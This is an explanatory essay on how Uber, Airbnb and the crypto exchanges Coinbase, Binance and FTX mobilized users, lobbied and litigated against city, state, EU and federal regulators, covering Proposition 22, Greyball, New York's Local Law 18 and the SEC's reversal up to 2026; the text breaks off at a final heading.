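In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to slow the growth of New York's ride-hailing fleets while the city studied traffic. Uber mobilized its users against the plan. It added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait and led users to a petition. The proposal would have limited new cars without removing existing ones, so it is hard to see how waits could have grown that long. Uber also gave free rides to people who would join a protest at City Hall, and the city received over 20,000 emails in five days, according to Barry and Pollman. The campaign worked, and the mayor dropped the plan on July 22, before the council voted.

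Three years later, on August 8, 2018, the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licenses for ride-hailing cars for a year, and it told the city's taxi commission to set minimum pay for drivers. Uber again asked its riders to object, but this time it lost. By then the streets were more crowded and several indebted taxi and livery drivers had killed themselves. Groups that represented drivers supported the bill, so Uber could no longer claim to speak for both riders and drivers.

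State politicians could not easily help the company either. In the first half of 2017, Uber spent $1.8 million on lobbying in New York, more than any other group, to make ride-hailing legal statewide. The resulting law exempted New York City, which continued to set its own rules and has kept a limit on new licenses in some form ever since.

### Austin, 2016 and 2017

Austin's city council decided in December 2015 to require ride-hailing drivers to have their fingerprints checked, as taxi drivers did. Uber had already targeted Ann Kitchen, who chaired the council's mobility committee, by adding a "Kitchen" option to its app that offered riders a horse and buggy. Uber and Lyft then collected signatures for a replacement ordinance without the fingerprint rule, and the council put the proposal to a public vote.

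Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million on the campaign, roughly $200 per vote for their side. They lost the May 7, 2016 vote, with about 56 percent against them, and stopped service in the city two days later. Smaller companies and a new nonprofit, RideAustin, took over and fingerprinted their drivers. Fingerprinting evidently did not make the business impossible, though it may have made fast growth harder by discouraging part-time drivers.

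The Texas legislature overruled Austin's voters a year later. About 20 Texas cities had passed ride-hailing rules since 2014, and the new law, HB 100, canceled them all. Drivers no longer needed fingerprint checks or city permits, and they could work longer than the 12 hours in 24 that Austin and Houston had allowed. Austin's mayor testified against the bill, as did officials from Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Uber had 26 lobbyists. Texas discloses lobbying spending only in ranges, but the two companies together spent between $1.2 million and $2.3 million in the first half of 2017, less than a third of what they had spent on the Austin vote. Both companies were back in Austin by the end of May.

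### Proposition 22

California's largest fight was over whether drivers were employees. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court adopted a test that made a worker an employee unless the company could show, among other things, that the work was outside its usual business. That is hard for a ride-hailing company to show about its drivers. The legislature wrote the test into law in 2019, and in August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply. Both threatened to shut down in California, and an appeals court put the order on hold hours before it was due to take effect.

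By then the companies had drafted their own law for the November ballot. Proposition 22 made app-based drivers independent contractors if the companies met certain conditions. Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments* records that it also preempted local regulation. The legislature could amend it only by a seven-eighths vote. Drivers would get at least 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for time spent carrying passengers or driving to pick them up. They would also get accident insurance and, if they worked enough hours, money toward health coverage.

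Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies spent about $205 million on the campaign, a record for a California ballot measure at the time. Their opponents, mostly unions, spent around $20 million. The measure passed with 58.6 percent of the vote. The companies spent about $20 for each yes vote, a tenth of the amount in Austin, where Uber and Lyft had lost. The measure's terms may have helped, because Californians could vote for both cheap rides and some new benefits for drivers, whereas Austin's voters had been asked to drop a safety check.

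A group of drivers and a union sued to overturn the measure. A trial judge struck it down in 2021, an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on July 25, 2024, in *Castellanos v. State of California*. The challengers argued that voters could not exclude drivers from workers' compensation because California's constitution gives the legislature "plenary" power over it. The court held only that voters share this power, and did not decide whether contractor status was fair to drivers.

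### Greyball and the Uber Files

While its legal status was uncertain, Uber also tried to keep officials from enforcing the law. Its Greyball program, which the *New York Times* revealed in March 2017, used data from the app to identify people who were probably inspectors, then showed them cars that did not exist or refused their requests. Uber used it in places including Boston, Las Vegas and Portland. Portland's transportation bureau later found that in 16 days of illegal operation, the company had tagged 16 officials' accounts and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. Uber defended the program as protection against people who meant to harm its drivers, but soon said it would stop using it against officials. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry.

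Uber deliberately made itself harder for people to understand by using Greyball. An inspector who opened the app saw a different service from the one everyone else was using, and would have had trouble detecting this from the app itself.

The Uber Files are more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, leaked them to the *Guardian*, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. In July 2022, the journalists reported that Uber had planned to spend $90 million on lobbying and public relations in 2016 and had paid prominent economists for research it could use in its campaigns. They also reported that Neelie Kroes, a former vice-president of the European Commission, had informally helped Uber during a period when she was supposed to stay out of such work. She denied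 this. Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, had discussed a deal in which Uber would give up UberPop, the European version of UberX, and France would make it easier to become a licensed driver.

Uber also had a "kill switch" that cut its office computers off from company data, and staff used it during at least a dozen raids by the authorities. When taxi drivers attacked Uber cars in Paris, Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, wanted a counter-protest and wrote that "violence guarantee[s] success". A spokesperson for Kalanick denied that he was proposing to exploit drivers' safety. Uber said it would not make excuses for its past conduct and that it had changed under the chief executive who took over in 2017.

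The documents are good evidence of what Uber's managers wanted and whom they met, but weaker evidence that these efforts worked. Despite its money and access, Uber lost most of its fights over unlicensed drivers in Western Europe.

### Where the companies had to conform

On December 20, 2017, the European Court of Justice decided a case that Barcelona taxi drivers had brought against Uber. Uber argued that it provided an online information service, which European law protects from many national licensing rules. The court concluded that Uber was a transport service because it set the maximum fare, collected the money and had some say over the cars and drivers, and because these drivers would not have been carrying these passengers without the app. Each country could therefore apply its own taxi law to Uber. San Francisco's Luxor Cab had unsuccessfully made much the same argument as the court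 in 2013.

Denmark passed a law in 2017 that required taxis to have meters and seat sensors. Uber closed there that April and returned only in 2025, working with licensed taxis. In the Netherlands, Uber launched UberPop in 2014 and kept running it after a court upheld the ban on it. It ended the service in late 2015 but stayed in the country with licensed drivers. *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (2019), by Peter Pelzer, Koen Frenken and Wouter Boon, studies this episode as a failed attempt to change the Dutch taxi law.

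London was harder for Uber to leave, since it had about 40,000 drivers and 3.5 million users there. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew its license, citing the way Uber reported serious crimes, checked its drivers, and had explained Greyball. More than 800,000 people signed a petition supporting the company, but its appeal went to a magistrate, who had no reason to consider the petition. Uber admitted in court that the refusal had been right, described its reforms, and got a license for 15 months. The authority refused again in 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had put their photos on other drivers' accounts and made at least 14,000 trips. Uber won that appeal too, after tightening its identity checks.

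In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category between employee and contractor, with rights to a minimum wage and paid holidays. Uber's contracts described drivers as independent businesses that dealt directly with passengers, but the judges gave more weight to the fact that Uber set the fares and penalized drivers who turned down too many trips. Uber reclassified more than 70,000 drivers as workers the next month.

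*The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2023) compares New York, Madrid and Berlin and describes "contentious compliance", in which Uber adapts to rules while it continues to fight them.

### Why one strategy had different results

Thelen compared how the United States, Germany and Sweden responded to Uber. She hand-coded 631 newspaper articles about Uber and regulation for the issues, the people involved and where the conflict took place, then used interviews and documents to trace events in each country. Differences in earlier taxi regulation did not explain the outcomes. Germany and the United States had both regulated taxis heavily before Uber came, yet Germany almost entirely shut Uber down. Sweden had regulated taxis lightly but ended up stricter than the United States.

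She argues that Uber met different outcomes because it raised a different problem in each place and so faced different opponents. In the United States the conflict was spread over hundreds of city councils and state legislatures, where Uber could play one place off against another and present itself as the riders' champion against a taxi monopoly. German taxi companies had national associations, which went to court within months and had won a nationwide ban on UberPop by March 2015. Uber had never recruited enough drivers there to make waits short, so few Germans had come to depend on it. In Sweden the dispute was about tax. Taxi companies, unions and the tax authority argued together that untaxed fares threatened the welfare state. Sweden ended UberPop but adjusted its taxi rules so that UberX could continue with licensed drivers.

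Newspaper counts show what editors thought was worth covering, which is not quite the same as what moved officials. The case histories still support her account, but Uber had millions of users in London and had to change anyway, because licensing officials and judges made the decisions there. Pollman and Barry's condition that politicians make the decision seems to matter as much as a large following.

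Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, compared how US cities, state legislatures and courts dealt with Uber. They found that Uber ignored the taxi rules, and that officials then kept those rules but wrote a separate set for Uber. Economists have long used "capture" to describe an established industry controlling its own regulator. Collier, Dubal and Carter call Uber's case "challenger capture" because the company was a newcomer. They also argue that riders and drivers had little power of their own and depended on Uber to represent them. This worked better for riders, who wanted the same thing as Uber. Drivers often wanted something different and took their complaints to court, where they had not succeeded by 2018.

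The companies did not entirely control their riders. Wen and colleagues studied every state from 2012 to 2019, recording when the companies asked users to petition the state government, what share of the state's lobbyists the companies employed, and how many of four strict safety rules the state adopted. States where the companies mobilized users were more than four times as likely to legalize ride-hailing, but their safety rules were about 75 percent stricter. States where the companies employed a larger share of lobbyists were also more likely to legalize it, but had looser rules.

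The companies did not choose at random where to mobilize users, and Wen and colleagues do not claim that the petitions caused the stricter rules. But they found a link between the two only where users could edit their messages. Some riders may have asked for rides to be both legal and safer in the same email. Uber seems to have noticed the problem. Its state petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of its lobbyists kept growing.

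### What the companies accepted, and the law in 2026

Insurance was the first large concession. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver who was waiting for a request hit and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco. Uber said he was not working for it at the time. California closed that gap in 2014 with a law that required coverage whenever a driver had the app on. In March 2015 the companies and car insurers agreed on a model that set coverage for each stage of a trip, and many states adopted it. In January 2026 California lowered the coverage it requires for injuries caused by uninsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident.

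Uber and Lyft accepted criminal record checks for their drivers but resisted fingerprinting. They lost that argument in New York City, which requires their drivers to hold city licenses and give fingerprints like any other for-hire driver.

Data reporting has probably given regulators more power than they expected. California required yearly reports that included where riders had requested trips and where drivers had accepted them. Uber paid a $7.6 million penalty in 2016 for withholding some of this data. New York collects a record of every trip, and its taxi commission used these records to calculate the minimum driver pay that took effect in 2019.

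Ride-hailing is now legal and routine across the United States, and most of the remaining disputes are about drivers' pay and status. States still override cities, but the companies gain less from this than they did in Texas. When Minneapolis set minimum pay in 2024, Uber and Lyft threatened to leave. Minnesota replaced the city's rates with lower statewide ones, which the companies accepted. In Massachusetts that year, the companies agreed to pay $175 million and guarantee drivers $32.50 an hour for time spent on trips, and voters then gave drivers the right to unionize. A 2025 California law gave drivers there the same right as part of a bargain that included the insurance cut, though they remain independent contractors.

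A 2024 European Union directive presumes that people who work through an app are employees if the company directs and controls them. A company that disagrees must prove otherwise. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law.

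## Home-sharing: Airbnb

Airbnb, founded in San Francisco in 2008, lets people rent out a room or a whole home to travelers and takes a fee on each booking. Like Uber, it organized its users against laws that threatened it, which worked well at first. But several cities have since taken back much of what they had allowed, and most of its short-term listings in New York City are gone.

### Rules for hosts, fees for the platform

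Airbnb's hosts faced laws written for other purposes. Zoning rules in many American cities kept paid lodging out of residential districts, and hotels needed licenses, fire inspections and tax accounts. Biber and colleagues point out that such rules fit hosts badly. A 500-room hotel has staff who can meet the fire inspector, but someone who lets a spare bedroom ten days a year is probably at work when the inspector comes. San Francisco had banned short-term rentals altogether since 1981, and in 2010 New York State made it illegal to let a home in an apartment building for less than 30 days unless a permanent resident was also staying there.

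These laws applied to whoever owned or occupied the home, since there had rarely been anyone else to hold responsible. Airbnb owned no rooms and described itself as a website where other people advertised theirs. The federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects websites from most liability for what users post. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's co-founder and chief executive, said the law had categories for businesses and for people, but that the sharing economy had created a third, "people as businesses".

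In 2012, Nigel Warren, a New York tenant, rented out his bedroom for three nights while he was away. The city cited his landlord, and in 2013 a judge imposed a $2,400 fine, which Warren expected to pay. Airbnb, which risked only some legal fees, joined the appeal and won because Warren's roommate had been at home.

This split helped Airbnb grow. It could add thousands of homes without buying, inspecting or licensing any of them, while each host took a small legal risk and seldom faced a penalty. To enforce its rules, a city had to find the homes one at a time from listings that did not show an exact address, and each successful case removed only one listing.

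Only Airbnb knew who all its hosts were. When New York's attorney general demanded their names and addresses, the company went to court and got the demand thrown out as too broad. It handed over anonymized data after a narrower demand. The attorney general's report, published in October 2014, found that nearly three quarters of the city's Airbnb units appeared to be rented illegally. About 6 percent of hosts had three or more units, and they took 37 percent of the revenue, whereas Airbnb's advertisements usually featured people who rented out their own homes to help pay the bills.

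### Proposition F and the host clubs

San Francisco legalized short-term rentals in 2014, after Airbnb's hosts had ignored the ban for six years. The law required hosts to register with the city and limited how many nights they could rent out a home while away. Most did not register, and the city had trouble enforcing either rule.

Housing activists, landlords, neighborhood groups and hotel workers' unions thought the law was too weak and collected enough signatures to put a stricter one on the November 2015 ballot. Proposition F would have capped all short-term rentals at 75 nights a year and required hosts and platforms to report every quarter on how the rentals were used. It would also have let neighbors sue over violations.

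Airbnb spent about $8 million to defeat the measure, many times what the measure's supporters had. As *Design Thinking* recounts, it also sent hosts and guests door to door. Airbnb said it had 138,000 users in the city, many of them residents who used it when they traveled. On November 3, about 55 percent of voters rejected the measure. The campaign also did Airbnb some harm. The company had to apologize for posters that suggested how public services might spend the hotel tax it collected, such as by keeping the library open later.

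The next day Chris Lehane, Airbnb's head of policy and a former aide in Bill Clinton's White House, announced that the company would help hosts form "home sharing clubs" in 100 cities. He compared them to guilds. Airbnb said the clubs would be independent and would choose their own goals, but it paid organizers to start and support them. The sociologist Luke Yates, who interviewed former Airbnb staff, describes organizers who recruited sympathetic hosts and coached them to tell their stories to officials. The organizers preferred people who shared their own homes to landlords with several apartments. The hosts' opinions were presumably sincere, since many needed the income, but Airbnb decided which hosts were likely to reach officials.

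### Tax as a form of recognition

Airbnb could also offer cities money. Hotel guests pay an occupancy tax in most American cities, but few hosts collected it, and cities had trouble finding the hosts to bill them. In 2014 Airbnb began signing voluntary collection agreements, first with Portland and San Francisco. It added the tax to each guest's bill and paid the city a lump sum. By early 2017 it had more than 200 such agreements.

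The agreements gave the city an income that would shrink if it banned the business, and they let Airbnb present itself as a taxpayer and partner, but they did not make illegal rentals legal. Dan Bucks, a former head of Montana's revenue department, criticized the agreements in a 2017 study paid for by the hotel industry. Those he had seen typically waived back taxes and kept hosts' names and addresses from the tax authorities. His complaint is serious despite the study's funding, because a city that accepted those terms got the revenue without the information it needed to enforce its housing laws.

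Arizona went further in 2016, passing a law that let platforms collect the tax for the whole state and barred cities from banning short-term rentals. Uber and Lyft obtained the same kind of preemption. Tourist towns complained for years about empty houses and noise, and in 2022 the legislature let cities require permits again and suspend them for repeated violations.

According to *Design Thinking*, Airbnb offered early on to support a law that would tax its hosts, but New York State refused to make an agreement that legitimized the rentals. Instead, in October 2016, the state passed a law with fines of up to $7,500 for advertising an illegal rental. Airbnb sued within hours and settled by early December, after the city agreed to fine only hosts.

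### Making the platform responsible

San Francisco found a way to regulate the platform as well as its hosts. In June 2016, seven months after Airbnb won at the polls, the Board of Supervisors voted to fine platforms up to $1,000 a day for listing unregistered homes. Airbnb sued, arguing that the law punished it for what its users had posted. The board then dropped all restrictions on listings and instead made it a crime to collect a booking fee for an unregistered home.

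That November, a federal judge ruled that Airbnb was unlikely to win, because the city was regulating Airbnb's conduct in taking the fee and not its role as a publisher. Within a week, Lehane wrote that the company was ready to share information with the city. Roughly half of San Francisco's listings disappeared in January 2018, when registration became a condition of staying on the site.

In June 2018, before the New York City Council voted on a bill requiring platforms to hand over data about hosts, Airbnb published a report on the hotel industry's donations to council members. Morris (2018) reported in *Airbnb Says NYC Councillors are ‘Puppets’ of the Hotel Industry* that the donations came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The council passed the bill unanimously, but a federal judge blocked it on privacy grounds.

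Local Law 18, adopted in January 2022, used San Francisco's method. Hosts must register with the city, and platforms may not process a booking for an unregistered home. A host generally has to stay in the home with the guests, and can have no more than two, not counting small children. Most of the rentals that break these rules were already illegal, but the city now had a way to enforce the law.

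Enforcement began on September 5, 2023. The tracking project Inside Airbnb had counted about 22,000 short-term listings in the city that August, and under 7,000 remained in the first days of enforcement. A year later the number had fallen by more than 80 percent, according to *Airbnb asks NYC to roll back short-term rental law* (Lung, 2024). The hotel workers' union puts the drop at 92 percent in *Airbnb-backed bills fail in City Council* (Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, 2025). Registrations passed 3,500 only in the summer of 2026, according to *Short-Term Rental Registrations Surpass 3,500 for First Time Since City Overhaul* (City Limits, 2026).

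The union also says the law returned tens of thousands of apartments to the housing market. That is doubtful, because many hosts stayed on Airbnb and raised their minimum stay to 30 days, which the law allows. Airbnb argued in 2024 that the law had failed because rents had continued to rise, but they might have risen faster without it.

Research from before the law suggests that any effect on rents would be small. Kyle Barron, Edward Kung and Davide Proserpio studied neighborhoods across the United States and estimated that 1 percent more Airbnb listings raised rents by 0.018 percent. If that relationship held for an 80 percent drop in listings, which is a big extrapolation, New York's rents would be about 3 percent lower than otherwise. That would be hard to detect in a market where rents can move by more than that in a year. The effect was probably larger in the neighborhoods most popular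 with tourists. A study of Barcelona found that Airbnb had raised rents by 1.9 percent on average but by 7 percent in the areas with the most listings.

### Europe

European law also treated the platform and its hosts differently. In *Airbnb Ireland*, decided in December 2019, a French hotel and tourism association argued that Airbnb needed an estate agent's license. The European Court of Justice disagreed. Airbnb's hosts, unlike Uber's drivers, set their own prices and could have found customers in other ways, so the court classified Airbnb as an online information service, a status it had refused Uber in 2017. France could not enforce its licensing law against Airbnb because France had never notified the European Commission of that law.

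In September 2020 the same court decided *Cali Apartments*, a case about two owners in Paris who had repeatedly let studios to visitors without the city's permission. French courts had fined them and ordered them to turn the studios back into housing. The owners argued that requiring permission violated their freedom to provide services. The court held that a city could require permission if it had a shortage of long-term rental housing, because inspecting afterwards would be too late. Cities could now restrict the supply of homes on Airbnb's site, even though Airbnb had won its own case.

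Cities still needed to know where the homes were. Under a European Union regulation that has applied since May 20, 2026, platforms must show a host's registration number on each listing and make random checks in places with a registration system. They must also send the authorities data on addresses, nights and guests, and large platforms must do so monthly. The regulation does not limit short-term rentals, but it gives cities the information that New York's attorney general had to go to court to get.

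Barcelona plans to go furthest. In June 2024 Mayor Jaume Collboni announced that the city would let the licenses of all 10,101 tourist apartments expire by November 2028. He relied on a 2023 Catalan decree that replaced permanent licenses with five-year ones, and Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the decree in March 2025. Residents had been organizing against tourist apartments for a decade. They elected a housing activist, Ada Colau, as mayor in 2015, and in July 2024 some of them squirted tourists with water pistols at a protest. The apartments' owners say the plan amounts to expropriation. Unlike most of New York's hosts, they had licenses and were following the rules. The city will elect a new council in 2027, before the licenses run out.

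### New York, 2025 and 2026

After being shut out of most of its New York business, Airbnb turned to elections. In February 2025 it put $5 million into a super PAC, a group that can spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Gothamist's *Locked out of NYC, Airbnb is now single largest spender* (2025) reported that by April, Airbnb had spent more than anyone else on that year's city races. The Washington Examiner reported that one $1 million advertising campaign attacked three candidates for mayor, including Zohran Mamdani.

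Airbnb's election spending achieved little. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) records that the company spent over $163,000 on a candidate for Bronx borough president who lost by 37 points. It also paid for a billboard thanking a council member who had no primary that year. In the general election, Airbnb gave its super PAC $5 million but used only about 4 percent of it, according to Citizens Union's *Super PACs in the 2025 New York City General Election* (2025). Joe Gebbia, another of the company's founders, gave $3.5 million of his own money to groups supporting Andrew Cuomo, who lost the mayoral race to Mamdani.

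Airbnb backed two New York City bills that would have let hosts in one- and two-family houses rent to guests while the hosts were away. The hotel workers' union, tenant groups and community activists brought hundreds of people to City Hall to oppose them. The council was expected to vote on December 18, at its last meeting of the year, but the bills never reached the agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Airbnb’s NYC Comeback Dashed After Bill Easing Restrictions Dies* (2025).

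Airbnb's users were less help here than Uber's had been in 2015. Uber's riders lived in New York and could vote there, while most people who stay in a New York Airbnb vote somewhere else. The hosts could vote, but even 22,000 listings is a small number in a city of more than eight million people, where about two thirds of households rent. Tenants who never used Airbnb could still blame it for their rent or for strangers in the hallway, and hotel workers feared for their jobs. Many already belonged to a union or a tenants' association, so nobody had to organize them from scratch. Popularity with users had protected Airbnb only while the people harmed by home-sharing were less organized than the company. A similar coalition had supported Proposition F in San Francisco. It lost the vote but got much of what it wanted from the Board of Supervisors the following year, because the board had seen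 how many people were unhappy with the law.

Some of Airbnb's opponents have a financial interest, since hotels gain when Airbnb loses, and some hosts have a strong case. City Limits' *57,000 Empty Apartments and Not a Word of Apology* (2026), an opinion article, argues that many families needed the income to keep their houses. In what amounts to a reply, City Limits' *Protect NYC's Short-Term Rental Rules* (2026) warns that investors and private equity firms would turn apartments into tourist lodging.

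A new version of the legislation, for one- and two-family houses where the owner lives, has been in committee since April 30, 2026. It would allow up to four guests, not counting children, and the owner would not need to be present (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 879*, 2026). Airbnb had also said it would spend on the 2026 state elections. Super PACs spent a record $61.4 million on those races, including $15 million from Uber (Hughes, *Super PAC influence grows in New York's 2026 elections*, 2026). City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) does not list Airbnb's group.

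On November 30, 2026, Chesky publicly asked for a meeting with Mamdani. He proposed that people be allowed to rent out their primary homes if their leases permit it, and offered to have Airbnb collect the hotel tax. City Hall replied that it was not seeking to change the rules, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026).

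## Cryptocurrency exchanges: Coinbase, Binance and FTX

Uber and Airbnb fought mostly with cities and states, but the big cryptocurrency exchanges faced a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and argued largely in federal court. For both reasons, their success would have seemed unlikely under Pollman and Barry's list of conditions. Yet by 2026 Coinbase, the largest American exchange, had most of what it wanted from the SEC, though not the statute it wanted from Congress.

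### What an exchange does, and when a token is a security

A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. An exchange lets people trade tokens for dollars or other tokens by matching buyers with sellers, and it takes a fee. Most customers then leave their tokens with the exchange, so they depend on it to have the tokens when they want to withdraw them.

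In the stock market, exchanges match orders, brokers deal with customers, and clearing agencies settle the trades. Each registers separately with the SEC. A crypto exchange usually does all these jobs itself. If the tokens it lists are securities, it needs to register for each role, and their issuers normally have to register the tokens too. If the tokens are not securities, the exchange can operate mostly on state licenses for transmitting money.

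Whether a crypto token is a security depends on a 1946 Supreme Court case about Florida orange groves. The W. J. Howey Company sold people strips of a grove and offered to tend the trees and share the proceeds. The Court called this an investment contract, which is a kind of security, because the buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts. A start-up that sells tokens to fund a network it promises to build closely resembles Howey. Bitcoin doesn't, because no company runs it. Resold tokens are harder to classify, because someone who buys a token on an exchange rarely knows who the seller is, and the token's developers get none of the money.

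The SEC first applied the Howey test to tokens in 2017. It then applied the test mostly by suing people, and some of its own commissioners objected, as the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) recounts. Many exchanges would have preferred to be regulated by the CFTC (the Commodity Futures Trading Commission), a smaller agency. Gary Gensler, who became the SEC's chairman in 2021, thought the law was clear. He held that most tokens were securities and that exchanges should register. The exchanges answered that rules written for company shares gave them no workable way to register.

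### Coinbase

Coinbase opened in San Francisco in 2012 and collected the licenses that were available, including, in 2017, New York's special license for virtual currency businesses. In April 2021, after SEC staff had reviewed its prospectus, it listed its shares on Nasdaq, which meant publishing audited accounts. Coinbase later argued that the SEC would not have let an illegal business sell shares to the public. The SEC replied that reviewing a company's disclosures is not the same as approving its business.

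In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules on which tokens were securities. The agency had not yet answered when it sued the company on June 6, 2023. NYU SEED, a database of securities cases, lists the charges as operating an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. The complaint named 13 tokens that the SEC considered securities, including Solana and Cardano. Coinbase kept trading and fought the case.

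Coinbase did not do especially well in court. According to Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift*, in March 2024 the judge granted only a small part of its motion for an early ruling, dismissing a claim about its wallet software and letting most of the case go ahead. In January 2025 she allowed an immediate appeal, and an appeals court ruled in a separate case that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal to write rules.

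Coinbase followed nearly every rule except the one it was contesting. That helped it in Washington, because the dispute was about how to classify tokens and nobody had to defend a company accused of stealing.

### Binance

Changpeng Zhao started Binance in Shanghai in 2017 and moved it to Japan within months. The company then announced a move to Malta, but Malta's regulator said in 2020 that it had never licensed Binance. Zhao maintained that Binance, by then the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world, had no headquarters in the usual sense.

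In 2019 Binance officially closed its main site to Americans and sent them to a smaller, separate exchange, but its staff helped valuable American traders stay by disguising their locations. The chief compliance officer had told a colleague in 2018 that Binance was running an unlicensed securities exchange in the United States, and the SEC later included the message in its complaint.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to Justice Department charges of breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and transmitting money without a license, a felony that had made mobile-payment firms very careful. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept outside monitors. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program. He resigned, paid a $50 million fine and served four months in prison.

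Binance remained the largest exchange after its guilty plea. Having no headquarters had made it hard to supervise, but prosecutors could still charge Zhao, who had reason to settle and flew to Seattle to plead guilty.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019 and moved it from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021. He testified before Congress, asked the CFTC to approve a new way of handling customers' leveraged trades, and backed a Senate bill that would have put the CFTC in charge of much of the crypto market. He publicly gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats, while a colleague gave heavily to Republicans.

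All this time FTX was lending its customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. In November 2022 a leaked balance sheet raised doubts about Alameda, and Zhao announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTX's own token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX was about $8 billion short and filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said that customers' money had paid for many of the political donations.

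The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. It would have required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, which FTX was not doing even as Bankman-Fried lobbied for the bill. His support for regulation had persuaded many people in Washington that FTX was one of the responsible exchanges, though none of them had seen its books.

### Fairshake and Stand With Crypto

FTX's collapse left the industry with few allies in Congress, and in 2023 it began to build a much larger political operation through Fairshake, a super PAC. Fairshake has two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Most of the money came from Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

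The committees spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. They used about $40 million of it to oppose Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted crypto. They spent another $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and about $10 million each to support two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. Brown and Porter lost, and Slotkin and Gallego won. Fairshake said that 91 percent of its candidates had won, and it took credit for Brown's defeat. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the committees raise their win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who are sure to win anyway.

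Coinbase also tried to mobilize its users. In August 2023 it launched Stand With Crypto, which grades politicians on their views and asks supporters to contact them. By 2025 the group claimed more than two million members, but joining is free and takes only a short online form, so the total doesn't show how many members have written to an official or changed their vote.

There are reasons to doubt that many of them are active. The Federal Reserve's household survey found that only 7 percent of American adults had held or used cryptocurrency in 2023. Most of Fairshake's advertisements did not mention crypto and instead attacked or praised candidates on other issues, an odd choice if the group believed millions of people were voting on crypto. Few bitcoin holders faced a threat as immediate as the one that led Uber's riders in New York to write to City Hall about a service they used every week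 and thought they might lose.

### The agency changes its mind

Gensler left the SEC on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. The next day the acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a task force to develop clearer rules for crypto, and on February 27 the agency dropped the Coinbase case. The SEC (2025) said the dismissal would help it reform its approach and did not rest "on any assessment of the merits". Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the agency could not file the case again and that Coinbase would pay no fine and make no changes to its business. The SEC had already asked a court to pause its suit against Binance, which it dropped in May.

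Congress passed its first major crypto law that July. The GENIUS Act covers stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. An issuer must hold a dollar in cash or safe short-term assets for every token, publish its reserves monthly and follow money-laundering rules. These terms resemble Britain's 1844 bargain with joint-stock companies. The Senate approved the bill 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. Coinbase gained from the law because it shares the income on the reserves behind USDC, one of the biggest stablecoins.

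On October 23, 2025, Trump pardoned Zhao. The White House said that the previous administration had waged a war on cryptocurrency. Critics pointed out that an Abu Dhabi fund had bought a $2 billion stake in Binance using a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. Trump said he did not know Zhao. The pardon did not change any rule or overturn Binance's own conviction.

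In March 2026 the SEC and CFTC named 16 tokens that are not securities in themselves. The list includes Solana and Cardano, which the SEC had cited against Coinbase three years earlier. The agencies reason that these tokens get their value from a working network and from supply and demand, not from managers' efforts. In a footnote they add LBRY Credits, although the SEC had won a case in 2022 against the company that sold them. The two positions can be reconciled, but only narrowly, because the agencies still hold that someone can sell a non-security token through an investment contract.

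Under this reasoning, a network gets lighter treatment when nobody is in charge of it. Securities law requires managers to disclose what they know because investors depend on them, and that reason doesn't apply if there are no managers. Backers of an AI-run firm might make a similar argument, but it would be weaker because a firm that sells brake cables, for example, can injure people who never invested in it.

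On August 18 the SEC proposed rules that would let a new project raise up to $5 million over four years without full registration, and more established ones up to $75 million a year, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026). The proposal would also preempt state registration requirements, and Covington (2026) describes how a token could stop being subject to an investment contract. In September the SEC began allowing certain crypto projects to support trading in tokenized shares for five years without registering as exchanges, according to Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*.

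Most of this is easier to undo than a statute. The March document does not replace the Howey test, which binds the courts. The SEC also says in the document that it may revise its views, and a future chairman could do so without asking Congress.

### The market-structure bill and the 2026 elections

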